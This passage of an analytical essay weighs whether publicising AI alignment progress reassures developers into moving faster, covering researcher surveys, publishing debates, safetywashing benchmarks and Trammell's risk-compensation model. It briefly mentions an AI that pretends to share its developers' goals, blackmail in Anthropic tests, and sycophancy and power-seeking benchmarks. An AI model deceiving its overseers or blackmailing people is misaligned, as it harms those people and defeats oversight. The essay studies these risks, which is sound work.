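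A small field may even be more vulnerable to reassurance in one respect. When Adrià Garriga-Alonso left AI safety because he expected current methods to be enough, the safety workforce shrank by a larger proportion than the capabilities workforce would have grown if he had joined it. If ten of 600 technical safety researchers moved to capabilities, safety would lose 1.7 percent of its people, while a capabilities field of 100,000 would grow by 0.01 percent. AGI would not come measurably sooner, but researchers would make less progress on the remaining dangers before it came.

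### Whether anyone is holding back

The no-restraint argument appears in a reply to a post by the economist Philip Trammell on the Effective Altruism Forum. Trammell used AI as his running example of risk compensation, which is when people take more risk because something has become safer. A reader worried that others would conclude that the problem obviously applies to AI. The reader said it requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers are going much more slowly than they would if safety did not concern them. The reader did not think this was happening and thought it might never happen. If developers go as fast as they can whatever the danger, safety work makes AI safer without speeding them up.

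Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change. He described the most advanced systems then as neither very capable nor very dangerous, which gave developers little reason to hold back. A system that promised enormous benefits but carried a large risk might make them far more cautious, and there would then be more caution for safety improvements to undo. His answer implies that the no-restraint argument could be correct for years and stop being correct when the stakes are highest. Whether this has already begun to happen depends largely on why developers paused training and shelved releases in 2026.

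The reader had considered that future too, and remained fairly optimistic about it. If everyone is holding back, disaster is most likely to come from a developer who underestimates the risk and presses ahead. Much technical safety work makes this less likely by helping people agree on how large the risks are and how far each precaution reduces them. This defence applies better to tests that reveal dangers than to announcements of success, because an easily misread announcement could make a developer overconfident in the way the reader feared.

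Some of Wei Dai's readers raised a similar doubt about his claim that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved problem. One suspected that the real problem was how much risk leaders will tolerate, and expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if researchers clearly showed it had a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Another compared Dai's claim to an old assurance that nobody would connect an AGI to the open internet because people could keep it in a box. This reader suggested that companies connected their chatbots to the internet as soon as there was money in it, and gave Sydney as the example.

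This doubt weakens Dai's advice as well as his warning. Dai prefers making hidden problems visible to solving them, but showing leaders a problem achieves little if they will release a system regardless of what they know about it.

Neither doubt is evidence about what companies do, and the small number of safety researchers is poor evidence too. A company with ten safety staff might delay a product for months on their advice, while one with two hundred might always overrule them. Restraint also includes short delays, which companies can drop in response to good news about alignment.

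Governments and customers can also slow development, by restricting a system or refusing to buy it. News of alignment progress might reassure them even if it does not change a reckless company's plans. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reported a survey of US national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired flag officers. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for continuing to pursue global leadership in AI. Good news is most likely to sway people close to the limit of their tolerance, but many of these respondents no longer hold office, and the survey did not test how they would react to it.

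### What AI researchers say they want

The longest-running evidence on researchers' attitudes is a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. According to DailyAI, about 70 percent wanted to give safety research more priority.

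AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey of researchers in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio described the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at any of five major conferences or in one journal. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Of these, 72 percent wanted more or much more safety research.

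The survey also asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace than the current one, 29 percent chose the current pace, and 34 percent chose a slower pace. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent.

About a third of these researchers would prefer AI to slow down, which is too many to support the claim that hardly anyone in the field cares. But they may not be holding back themselves, because the question was about the pace of the whole world, and someone can want everyone to slow down while working at full speed. Similarly, nearly three quarters want more safety research, yet by most of the counts above only a few percent of the field, or fewer, do it. Many may think that others should do the work, or be unable to find a job in it.

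The wording of a question strongly affects how worried researchers appear. Asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median respondent in December 2024 said 10 percent, twice the figure of a year before. But in a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also described, only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Both results can be right, because someone may believe in a serious danger but spend most days thinking about something else. Even in the AI Impacts survey, 46 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83 percent about AI making it easier to spread false information. News that researchers had solved alignment would therefore not address many of the respondents'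 main worries.

Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, pointed out how widely the answers varied. A quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme loss of power at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. He concluded that the field could not agree on anything. Good news would do little to reassure researchers at 1 percent, who already have little fear, while those well above 25 percent might still want to slow down after halving their estimate.

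In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The Romanian site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that all had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. The French business site Alliancy reported in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* that nearly 40 percent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

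At face value, more than half now favoured slowing or pausing, compared with a third in December 2024. Opinion may well have shifted, since the survey came a few weeks after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction. But Cybernews asked only about the most powerful models, while AI Impacts asked about AI development in general. Even a random sample of 103 people would also have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

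### Why a few executives may matter more

The surveys are weakest on the people closest to the decisions. AI Impacts finds its respondents through academic publications, and the leading companies now publish less in the places it searches, so their staff are probably under-represented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) partly fills this gap with interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

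Even a perfect survey of company researchers would give each person's opinion equal weight, although a chief executive and a few colleagues decide when a company trains or releases a model. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, so ten or twenty people changing their minds could alter the pace of development even if the average opinion among thousands of researchers stayed the same. A change in that average might have no effect. Staff have some power because a company needs them and they can leave, but many of them would have to act together to stop a project that an executive could stop alone.

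Statements some of these people made in September 2026 show that concern about AI may do little to restrain those building it. The Center for AI Safety reported in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, said AI developers sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone. He thought they carry on because they have not taken the danger to heart, or because they feel trapped in a race with companies they consider less responsible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he was worried about losing control of AI, but that OpenAI was pursuing self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

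If competition keeps these companies going, good news about alignment cannot speed them up much, because fear was not slowing them down. That supports the no-restraint argument. But in the same month, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him. Companies that won't slow down alone might agree to do so together, but the agreement would depend on executives and governments continuing to believe that the danger is serious. President Trump was already calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Even if an alignment success changed no company's own schedule, opponents of an agreement could cite it as a reason not to have one.

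## The argument for publishing anyway, and how

Some alignment researchers accept that publishing their results could bring AGI closer but think they should publish anyway. They give several independent reasons.

### Reasons to publish

A safety method protects people from an AI only if the company building that AI uses it. A reader made this point in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation with a co-founder of MIRI. The reader wanted as many people as possible to work on alignment, and wanted AI developers to hear about any results so they would be more likely to apply them.

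Suppose five companies each have a 4 percent chance of losing control of an AI, and one of them finds a method that halves the danger. If it keeps the method secret, the chance that at least one company loses control falls only from 18.5 to 16.8 percent. If all five use the method, the chance falls to 9.6 percent. These figures are invented, and they assume that publishing the method makes no company less careful. Even if it did, publishing would still be safer unless each company's risk rose from 2 percent to above 3.6 percent.

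Publishing also lets outsiders find a method's flaws. Someone trying to make a language model more capable can change the training procedure and measure whether the model predicts text better, but someone with a theory about how an AI might deceive its developers often has no such test. A LessWrong commenter argued in 2024 that alignment researchers are therefore more likely than capabilities researchers to go wrong when working alone, and need other people's criticism more.

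Shared evidence about the risks can also restrain a developer who underestimates them, as the reader who replied to Philip Trammell argued. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) described a split between experts who expected AI to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within decades and others who thought its abilities were overstated. In November 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy sought tests that would bring researchers with very different views much closer to agreement about near-term risks (*Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*). This argument supports publishing the results of such tests more than publicising an alignment success.

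A group that keeps its partial results secret has to produce a complete solution without outside collaborators or critics. One participant in the Yudkowsky discussion thought that this might be plausible for a project that gathered the best minds on the planet, as the Manhattan Project did, but that no AI safety organisation was close to that. The participant could also imagine secrecy becoming valuable near the end, when one group might be able to finish the work.

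### Aschenbrenner's race argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a stronger claim in a 2023 companion to his essay counting alignment researchers. He argued that even someone who only wants to win the race to AGI should invest heavily in alignment, because society may not let anyone deploy an AGI it doesn't trust.

He asked readers to imagine applying for approval of a drug with a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. He expected concern about AI to grow as systems became more powerful, until journalists, employees, company boards and the national security establishment all put pressure on developers. He cited covid as a precedent, because hardly anyone seemed to be paying attention in February 2020, a few weeks before the United States went into lockdown. He expected the response to AGI to be badly run too, but intense enough to obstruct deployment. A developer would then need a solution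 clear enough for people to broadly agree that it worked, since few would accept "probably not" when they asked whether an AGI would go out of control.

Aschenbrenner therefore agrees with those who fear publicity that the people who control deployment hold back while they can see an unsolved safety problem. He concludes that solving the problem is the way to win, whereas Wei Dai concludes that solving a visible problem can be harmful because it removes the reason to wait.

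If people wait until an AGI really is safe before agreeing that the alignment problem is solved, deploying it does no harm and Dai's objection disappears. If they agree too early, an alignment success could open the way for a dangerous system. Aschenbrenner's own forecast gives some reason to worry about this, because a public response as clumsy as he expected would probably miss some important problems. One of his readers noted that companies have no market incentive to solve some of the more speculative safety problems. But a clumsy response could also be too cautious, as Aschenbrenner thought the lockdowns suggested, and one alignment success might then do little to relax it.

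His argument is mostly about deployment. Another reader thought good rules for development would eventually be necessary but would be much harder to achieve than rules for deployment. If society blocks only public release, a company can keep training its models and using them internally. An alignment success would then mainly affect when customers get the system, and would bring AGI closer only through extra revenue and investment.

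It is also an argument for solving alignment, but not necessarily for publishing the solution. A developer who needs society's trust has to show outsiders evidence that its system is safe. But if trust decides who wins, the method behind that evidence is a valuable commercial secret. Aschenbrenner raised this in a footnote, asking whether companies would stop sharing alignment techniques with the public and with each other. If they did, the race he describes would produce plenty of publicity about success but few published methods. Other companies could feel reassured about the technology without getting the method that made one system safer.

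### The call to stop publishing

A 2024 LessWrong post made the opposite case, that people should stop publishing ideas and research about AI altogether and share them only in private, among trusted alignment researchers.

The post claims that building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is much harder than building an unaligned one, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. Hardly any research helps alignment alone, so most published work also helps the larger group. That group may even benefit more, because the post supposes that people who focus on alignment tend to reason better and so need fewer ideas from others. Alignment has to succeed before capabilities do, so a researcher should ask whether a result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, which the post argues is almost never the case.

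The post also answers several objections in advance. It argues that drawing more attention to an idea does some harm even if the idea is already public, that labelling an idea as dangerous still points people towards it, and that a small effect in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. It admits that alignment would be harder without open discussion, but not impossible, and considers this better than what was happening at the time. It suggests that people with nowhere private to share their work keep it to themselves.

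In the comments, the author made an exception for research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals, and said this was mostly good to publish. The author also said they wrote the post to make people weigh the effects of publishing, because many were not doing so.

Several readers thought ideas spread less easily than the case against publishing implies. One said it is hard to come up with ideas that help capabilities much, and harder to persuade anyone to use them. In this reader's view, researchers see so many ideas that they ignore most of those without strong experimental evidence, and the valuable knowledge is which ideas are correct. Another reader argued that fear of sharing turns into fear of thinking, and that the best people can't do their best work under "conditions of paranoid secrecy". A third pointed out that extra time before AGI is useful only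 if something useful happens in it, and expected much less to happen if everyone concerned about the risk stopped publishing.

The reader who set the 10 percent limit on how much safety researchers could add to capabilities was replying to this post too. That limit can be combined with the post's own standard, that alignment should be finished first. Suppose alignment needs A more years of work at the current speed and AGI needs T. If researchers stop publishing, alignment research slows by a fraction a and AGI research by a fraction c. Alignment is then late by

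A/(1 − a) − T/(1 − c) years.

If alignment takes 20 years (A) and AGI takes 10 (T) when everyone publishes, alignment is ten years late. Suppose silence slows AGI by 10 percent and halves the speed of alignment research, as in the reader's example. AGI then takes about 11 years and alignment takes 40, so alignment is 29 years late. With these dates, silence reduces the delay only if it slows alignment research by less than about 5 percent. Silence can still be justified if alignment researchers hardly need each other's ideas, but if they learn much from published work, publishing is better even by the post's own standard.

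One commenter suggested that the main disagreement was about what published alignment work had achieved. The commenter thought it had produced some real progress on alignment and very few capability advances, possibly none. Someone who thought that most of the work did nothing for alignment would be right to want it kept private, and might as well want it stopped.

Both sides were arguing mainly about the technique effect. One reader did worry that making AI more helpful to its users attracts investors who ignore the risk of extinction. But those investors are responding to a better product, so they would invest even if nobody described the work as alignment.

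### A survey on acceleration risks

Before Open Philanthropy announced its 2023 funding for research on measuring what language models can do, Cotra asked other people who worked on AI risk whether the funding would do more harm than good. She expected the research to bring superhuman AI closer, because better measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help developers improve their designs. But she thought the benefits were greater. The measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and make it possible to tie precautions to specific capabilities.

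In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*, Cotra (2023) reports that she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing AI risk for several years, and 30 replied. They included academics, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. She was trying to avoid the "unilateralist's curse": if any one of many people can take an action alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits may go ahead even though nearly everyone else thinks it harmful.

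Of the 30 people who replied, 11 were positive overall, 14 leaned positive, 4 had no idea and 1 leaned negative. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the plan at once and 11 saying they were torn or found it complicated. If all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a bare majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favour.

Four people allowed Cotra to publish their comments. Jonathan Uesato was confident that the funding would do good, and even more confident about tests for dangerous capabilities, which he thought were less likely to advance AI. Daniel Kokotajlo was also positive, but thought there was about a 50 percent chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Oliver Habryka thought that a $5 million project to train models on many game environments would be bad, but that projects under about $1 million would probably do more good than harm.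 He was less sure that interpretability research in general was beneficial.

Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the funding would help. He saw a good chance that the tests would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for what to do if they revealed danger. He was the only one of the four to raise anything like the reassurance effect.

The survey shows that a group of people worried about AI could support research that its funder expected to bring AGI closer. But one reader objected that Cotra had chosen the respondents and had much influence over funding in their field, and that their answers were not anonymous. She had also told them she wanted to launch the programme. More importantly, the question was about measuring what AI can do. Such measurements can alarm people as well as attract investment, so the answers are weak evidence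 of how the respondents would judge publicity for an alignment success.

### Limiting the details or the audience

Researchers can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states with their own AI projects publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, while keeping capabilities secret. It argues that this makes everyone safer because rivals become less likely to lose control of their AI, and that the publishing state keeps its lead because alignment methods don't help rivals train bigger models.

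According to the proposal, some methods, such as RLHF, improve both alignment and capabilities. A state would remove the details of these methods that are most useful for capabilities, and accept a small loss of its lead where it could not. The proposal lists interpretability tools, monitoring systems and the results of attempts to make a model misbehave as methods that add little to capabilities.

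This would limit the technique effect, but removing details also makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce a result and find its flaws. The policy would not limit the reassurance effect and might increase it, since it is partly intended to raise public trust. The policy also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's argument. If society will deploy only an AGI it trusts, a method that earns trust is a large advantage over rivals, and a state that publishes the method gives away some of its lead. The proposal calls for laws, an independent standards body and international inspections, on the grounds that state agencies would not publish voluntarily.

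A researcher can also limit the audience, at least at first. In the Yudkowsky discussion, one participant suggested sharing some results with perhaps 5 or 20 people. This caution seemed necessary for methods that might help capabilities much more than expected, and for methods that solved a narrow problem but that people might mistake for a full solution. A reader of the 2024 post similarly recommended that researchers form trusted groups, discuss possible side effects and then release a result in stages.

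The first readers outside such a group could be the safety teams at the leading AI companies, who would have to use the method. They could look for flaws before anyone made a public claim, and the news could not reassure investors, governments and smaller developers, who would not have heard it yet. But these companies are also the best placed to turn a useful technique into a more capable product, and their executives are among the people whose reassurance matters most. Sharing the work with them early therefore does little to reduce either effect where it would speed up AGI most. It also gives the largest developers an advantage and leaves out academics and independent researchers, who might be the most willing to criticise.

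### Reporting effects on capabilities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that researchers measure how a method affects a model's general abilities as well as its safety. Suppose two new training methods each raise a model's score on a safety test by ten points, but only the second also improves its general abilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this additional improvement a capabilities externality. They think more intelligence can make an AI either safer or more dangerous, so the second method's overall effect on safety is harder to judge.

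They ask researchers to report how much a method improves a safety measure, such as a model's ability to recognise unusual inputs, and how much it improves general performance, such as accuracy at identifying objects in photographs. A method improves the balance if it does more for safety than ordinary progress in capabilities would. The most cautious researchers would choose methods with almost no effect on general performance. The paper's appendix turns this analysis into a risk sheet, a set of questions that Zou, Phan and colleagues were answering when they warned that their own success might encourage a race.

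The rule helps researchers and funders avoid work with a large technique effect. But it requires extra experiments and, by the reasoning in the 2024 post, has another drawback. When researchers publish a measurement showing that a safety method also makes models more capable, capabilities researchers learn where to look. A researcher who finds a large effect might do better to report it privately first.

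The rule does much less to prevent false reassurance. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work could make models seem safer than they are and lead companies to deploy them earlier. They replied that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort, and some had no safety research team at all, but that the field should guard against a false sense of security in future. That was a reasonable description of many companies in 2022, but the reply only postpones the problem. A method that adds nothing to capabilities would get the best possible result under their rule, yet it could still convince a cautious executive that a dangerous model was ready to deploy.

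### Safetywashing

Developers can also present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general capability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and adjusted every column to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. With those weights written as PC₁, the capabilities score of model i is

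(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are reversed. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

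| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups of people alike | 33.2% |
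| TAP | Resists attempts to talk it out of its safeguards | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so the benchmarks in the first four rows follow general capability at least as closely as many capability tests do. A company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues found this weakness in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. Where the figures are negative, more capable models did worse, so a company could not improve those scores through scale alone.

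The result casts doubt on claims about alignment in particular, because MT-Bench was a standard measure of it. Ren and colleagues argued that benchmarks based on human preferences largely measure capability, since people prefer answers from smarter models. They asked designers of new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores correlate with capability, and asked developers to claim an improvement in safety only when it was larger than general progress would bring.

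One simple way to apply this is to take a model's safety score and subtract the score expected of a model with the same general capabilities. Suppose a company's old model scored 70 on a safety test and its new one scores 84, but other models as capable as the new one score 80 on average. The company could advertise a gain of 14 points, but only 4 of those points are above what is expected of a model that capable.

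This rule would remove reassurance based only on a model being larger. It might also weaken the technique effect a little, by giving researchers less credit for safety work that mainly makes models more capable. But it would give little credit to some work that prevents harm, such as making a model more accurate about medicine. It would also require developers to publish comparable results for many models, and those results can go out of date. Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, and recommended repeating the analysis as training methods change.

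Newer research on AI agents gives some reason to think that researchers can tell real safety progress from general progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found that the two seemed only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general capability gains would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and noted preliminary evidence from several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. If that holds up, a company would find it harder to pass off a more capable agent as a safer one.

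The tests are still a weak point. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found recurring gaps between the behaviour they measure and the claims about risk that people base on them. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who had built safety benchmarks were often unsure whether anyone used them, and some doubted that published benchmarks meant much. A developer could therefore follow the rule exactly and still report progress on something of little importance.

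### Stating what a result leaves open

Anthropic's work on blackmail would probably satisfy Ren and colleagues, because its researchers got large improvements by changing the training examples rather than by building a more capable model. But Dai worries about real progress like this, and that argument applies even when nobody exaggerates. The obvious precaution is to say which problems a result leaves unsolved.

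Participants in the Yudkowsky discussion disagreed about whether this would work. One imagined a method that solves a large part of alignment without advancing capabilities, but doesn't address the problem of an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. This participant said it might be better to keep the method secret if large organisations would mistake it for a full solution. Another replied that the inventor could publish the method along with its flaws. The first answered that a warning achieves little if readers don't believe the unsolved problem exists.

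The second participant also doubted that a flawed solution would change much, since many developers would press ahead without any solution. This is the no-restraint argument again. If it is right, a flawed solution would do little to reassure developers, so neither secrecy nor warnings would prevent much reassurance.

Warnings also get lost when other people use a result. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Its ambiguous questions reveal whether a model falls back on stereotypes, while its unambiguous ones mainly check whether the model can find the answer in the text. The designers clearly presented the unambiguous questions as a comparison, but Google DeepMind and other developers still reported results on them as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues concluded that rules about how to use a benchmark are too weak, and that designers should build benchmarks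 that models can't pass just by being more capable.

Adding a warning takes almost no effort, though it gives up some good publicity. It directly addresses the reassurance effect but not the technique effect, since a method works equally well with or without a warning. The warning is less likely to get lost if it is part of the claim itself. "Our current models did not blackmail anyone in this test" is harder to misread than "we have eliminated blackmail", even when a long list of qualifications follows the latter. But people who don't know about the remaining problems won't learn about them from the narrower claim, so Dai's advice to make hidden problems visible also applies to people who publish successes.

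## A model of developers who trade added safety for speed

Philip Trammell's post of May 2024, which prompted the exchange about "meaningful restraint", contains a small mathematical model of how a developer responds when AI becomes safer. In the model, safety work can put everyone in more danger even if the developer is rational, knows the risks exactly and wants to avoid a catastrophe. Trammell borrowed the idea of risk compensation from research on car drivers. He offered the model to help people who know the field judge how large the effect is for AI, and did not claim that it is large.

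### The developer's choice

In the model, a single developer releases an AI that either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The developer chooses C, which measures how capable the AI is, how widely it is deployed, or both. S is the amount of safety work that other people have already done, which the developer takes as given. Trammell defines zero C as the highest level of capability that carries no risk of catastrophe, so a developer who chooses zero can still have an AI.

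The chance of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Survival is certain when C is zero. More capability makes it less likely and more safety work makes it more likely. If C and S both double, it stays the same.

If all goes well, the developer gets a benefit of C + k. A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, so k is the value it places on life without risky AI. Trammell thought k was presumably positive for most developers. The expected benefit is the chance of survival times the benefit of surviving:

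exp(−C/S) · (C + k)

To find the best C, take the derivative with respect to C and set it to zero:

exp(−C/S) · [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be, which gives C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, this would make C negative, and the developer chooses zero instead. Otherwise, putting C = S − k back into the formula for survival gives

P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(k/S − 1)

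When k is positive, this gets smaller as S grows.

Suppose k is 1 and S is 2. The developer sets C to 1, and the chance of survival is exp(−1/2), or 0.61. If researchers then double S to 4, the developer triples C to 3, and the chance of survival falls to exp(−3/4), or 0.47. It would have risen to 0.78 if the developer had left C at 1.

The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards. Its expected benefit rises from 1.21 to 1.89, whereas leaving C at 1 would have raised it only to 1.56. It accepts a larger risk because it would now gain much more from success.

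Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. The improvement makes carrots cheaper, and a shopper may respond by buying so many more carrots that she buys fewer potatoes. In this analogy, carrots are capability and potatoes are survival. Doubling S lets the developer double capability at the same risk, but the developer may increase capability further and accept a higher risk.

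How much the developer raises C when S doubles depends on k. If k is zero, it exactly doubles C, and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. A developer with a k of 1 has something to lose, so it starts out more cautious and gives up more of that caution as S rises. If k is −1, meaning that the developer considers life without risky AI worse than a catastrophe, it starts out reckless, and doubling S from 2 to 4 raises the chance of survival from 0.22 to 0.29. In this model, safety work lowers the chance of survival only when the developer prefers life without risky AI to a catastrophe.

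In the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues described, the developer goes ahead too early because other people bear most of the harm. Trammell's developer, by contrast, counts the catastrophe as a total loss to itself and still takes more risk when AI becomes safer.

### Why restraint decides whether safety work helps

In the model so far, more capability always brings the developer more benefit. Trammell thought this unrealistic, because at any time there is a point beyond which more capability or wider deployment would not be worthwhile, even if it were perfectly safe. He therefore added an upper bound on C. The developer's restraint is the gap between this bound and the C it chooses.

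Suppose the bound is 1. With k at 1 and S at 2, the developer chooses a C of 1, as before, but that is now as fast as it would go if safety were no concern. When S rises to 4, the developer has no use for more capability, so C stays at 1 and the chance of survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78.

The table compares this with two other bounds. The figures come from putting numbers into Trammell's formulas and are not his own.

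| Upper bound on C | C when S is 2 | C when S is 4 | Survival when S is 2 | Survival when S is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| None | 1 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The three developers start with the same AI and the same risk, and differ only in how much they are holding back. The developer that isn't holding back keeps the full safety benefit of the improvement. The developer with a bound of 2 is running at half its limit, and speeds up just enough to cancel the benefit. The developer with no bound speeds up even more and ends up with more risk than before. The dispute over whether anyone is holding back therefore affects whether safety work is judged to help or harm, as well as by how much.

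A large enough improvement helps even when the developer starts with a lot of restraint. With a bound of 3, survival is least likely when S is 4. Beyond that point the developer has no more restraint to give up, so the chance of survival rises to 0.61 when S is 6 and 0.78 when S is 12. Trammell expected that safety work would typically raise the danger before lowering it, and thought the history of aircraft fitted this pattern. If he is right, the danger is greatest when alignment work has only partly succeeded.

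He also pointed out that the sudden change at the bound is artificial. A real developer close to its limit would probably still respond a little to better safety.

### Real safety and perceived safety

The developer chooses C according to how safe it thinks AI is, while the chance of survival depends on how safe AI really is. In the model, progress raises the actual S and publicity raises the perceived S. If the two differ, the chance of survival is

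P = exp(−(perceived S − k)/actual S)

The next table, again arithmetic based on Trammell's formulas, uses a k of 1 and no upper bound.

| Situation | Actual S | Perceived S | C | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress and no news | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Real progress, correctly perceived | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| News of progress that has not happened | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Real progress that the developer fails to notice | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 |

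False good news does the most harm, because the developer takes the extra risk without the extra protection. Accurate news also leaves people worse off here than no progress would. But these results depend on the developer holding back. If C cannot exceed 1, the developer chooses a C of 1 in all four situations, so the news makes no difference and survival is 0.61 or 0.78, depending on the actual S.

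Trammell suggested that, other things being equal, researchers should prefer work that reduces risk by more than people think, and gave secret safety work as the extreme case. But he added that a method presumably does nothing for safety unless the developer knows about it and uses it. Hiding a method from the developer would therefore leave the actual S at 2, so it would not produce the result in the last row.

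The developer reaches 0.78 only if it uses the method while underestimating it. This could happen if its engineers adopted a published technique that its executives never heard about, or if researchers described their results very cautiously. Deliberately understating a result would be dishonest, and would also give developers less reason to adopt the method. Correcting an exaggeration has neither drawback, and in the table it moves a developer from 0.22 back to 0.61. One of Trammell's readers similarly suggested that when people think a project has reduced risk by much more than it has, it is worth spending time correcting them.

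Trammell also considered a developer that always behaves as if people had done twice as much safety work as they really have. When k is 1, the chance of survival is then 0.22 if S is 2 and 0.17 if S is 4. Survival is always less likely than with a developer that judges S correctly, but each improvement in safety still changes it in the same direction. Risk compensation becomes stronger when a developer overreacts to a particular advance. If it correctly judges S to be 2 and then mistakes a doubling for a quadrupling, the chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.17, instead of to 0.47.

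### Trammell's advice

Trammell tentatively suggested that people who want to make a catastrophe less likely choose safety work whose benefits arrive long before developers can respond with more capability. He also suggested improving the safety of the moderately capable systems that developers will deploy anyway, without making it equally attractive to deploy the more capable ones they are holding back. He acknowledged other good reasons to work on the most capable systems, including that fewer people may be doing so.

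Trammell also recommended looking for ways to reduce risk other than making AI safer to use. One is a policy that both improves safety and limits capability. In the model, a legal limit on C works like the upper bound. Another is to show developers that a system is more dangerous than they think, for example by testing it for dangerous abilities. This lowers perceived S without lowering actual S. He warned that these approaches could backfire too, though for different reasons.

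### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula for survival affects the size of the result more than its direction. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 − C²/S, another formula Trammell considered. With k at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 makes the developer increase C from about 0.55 to 0.87, and survival falls from 0.85 to 0.81, a loss of 4 percentage points rather than 13. The numbers in the tables therefore illustrate the logic and are not forecasts.

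Trammell himself expected risk compensation usually to be partial. One reason is that many developers may not be far below their limits. Another is that developers take time to respond to an improvement in safety, and until they do, the chance of survival in the example stays at its higher level of 0.78. This delay also makes risk compensation hard to measure, since a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a paper can't conclude that none will follow.

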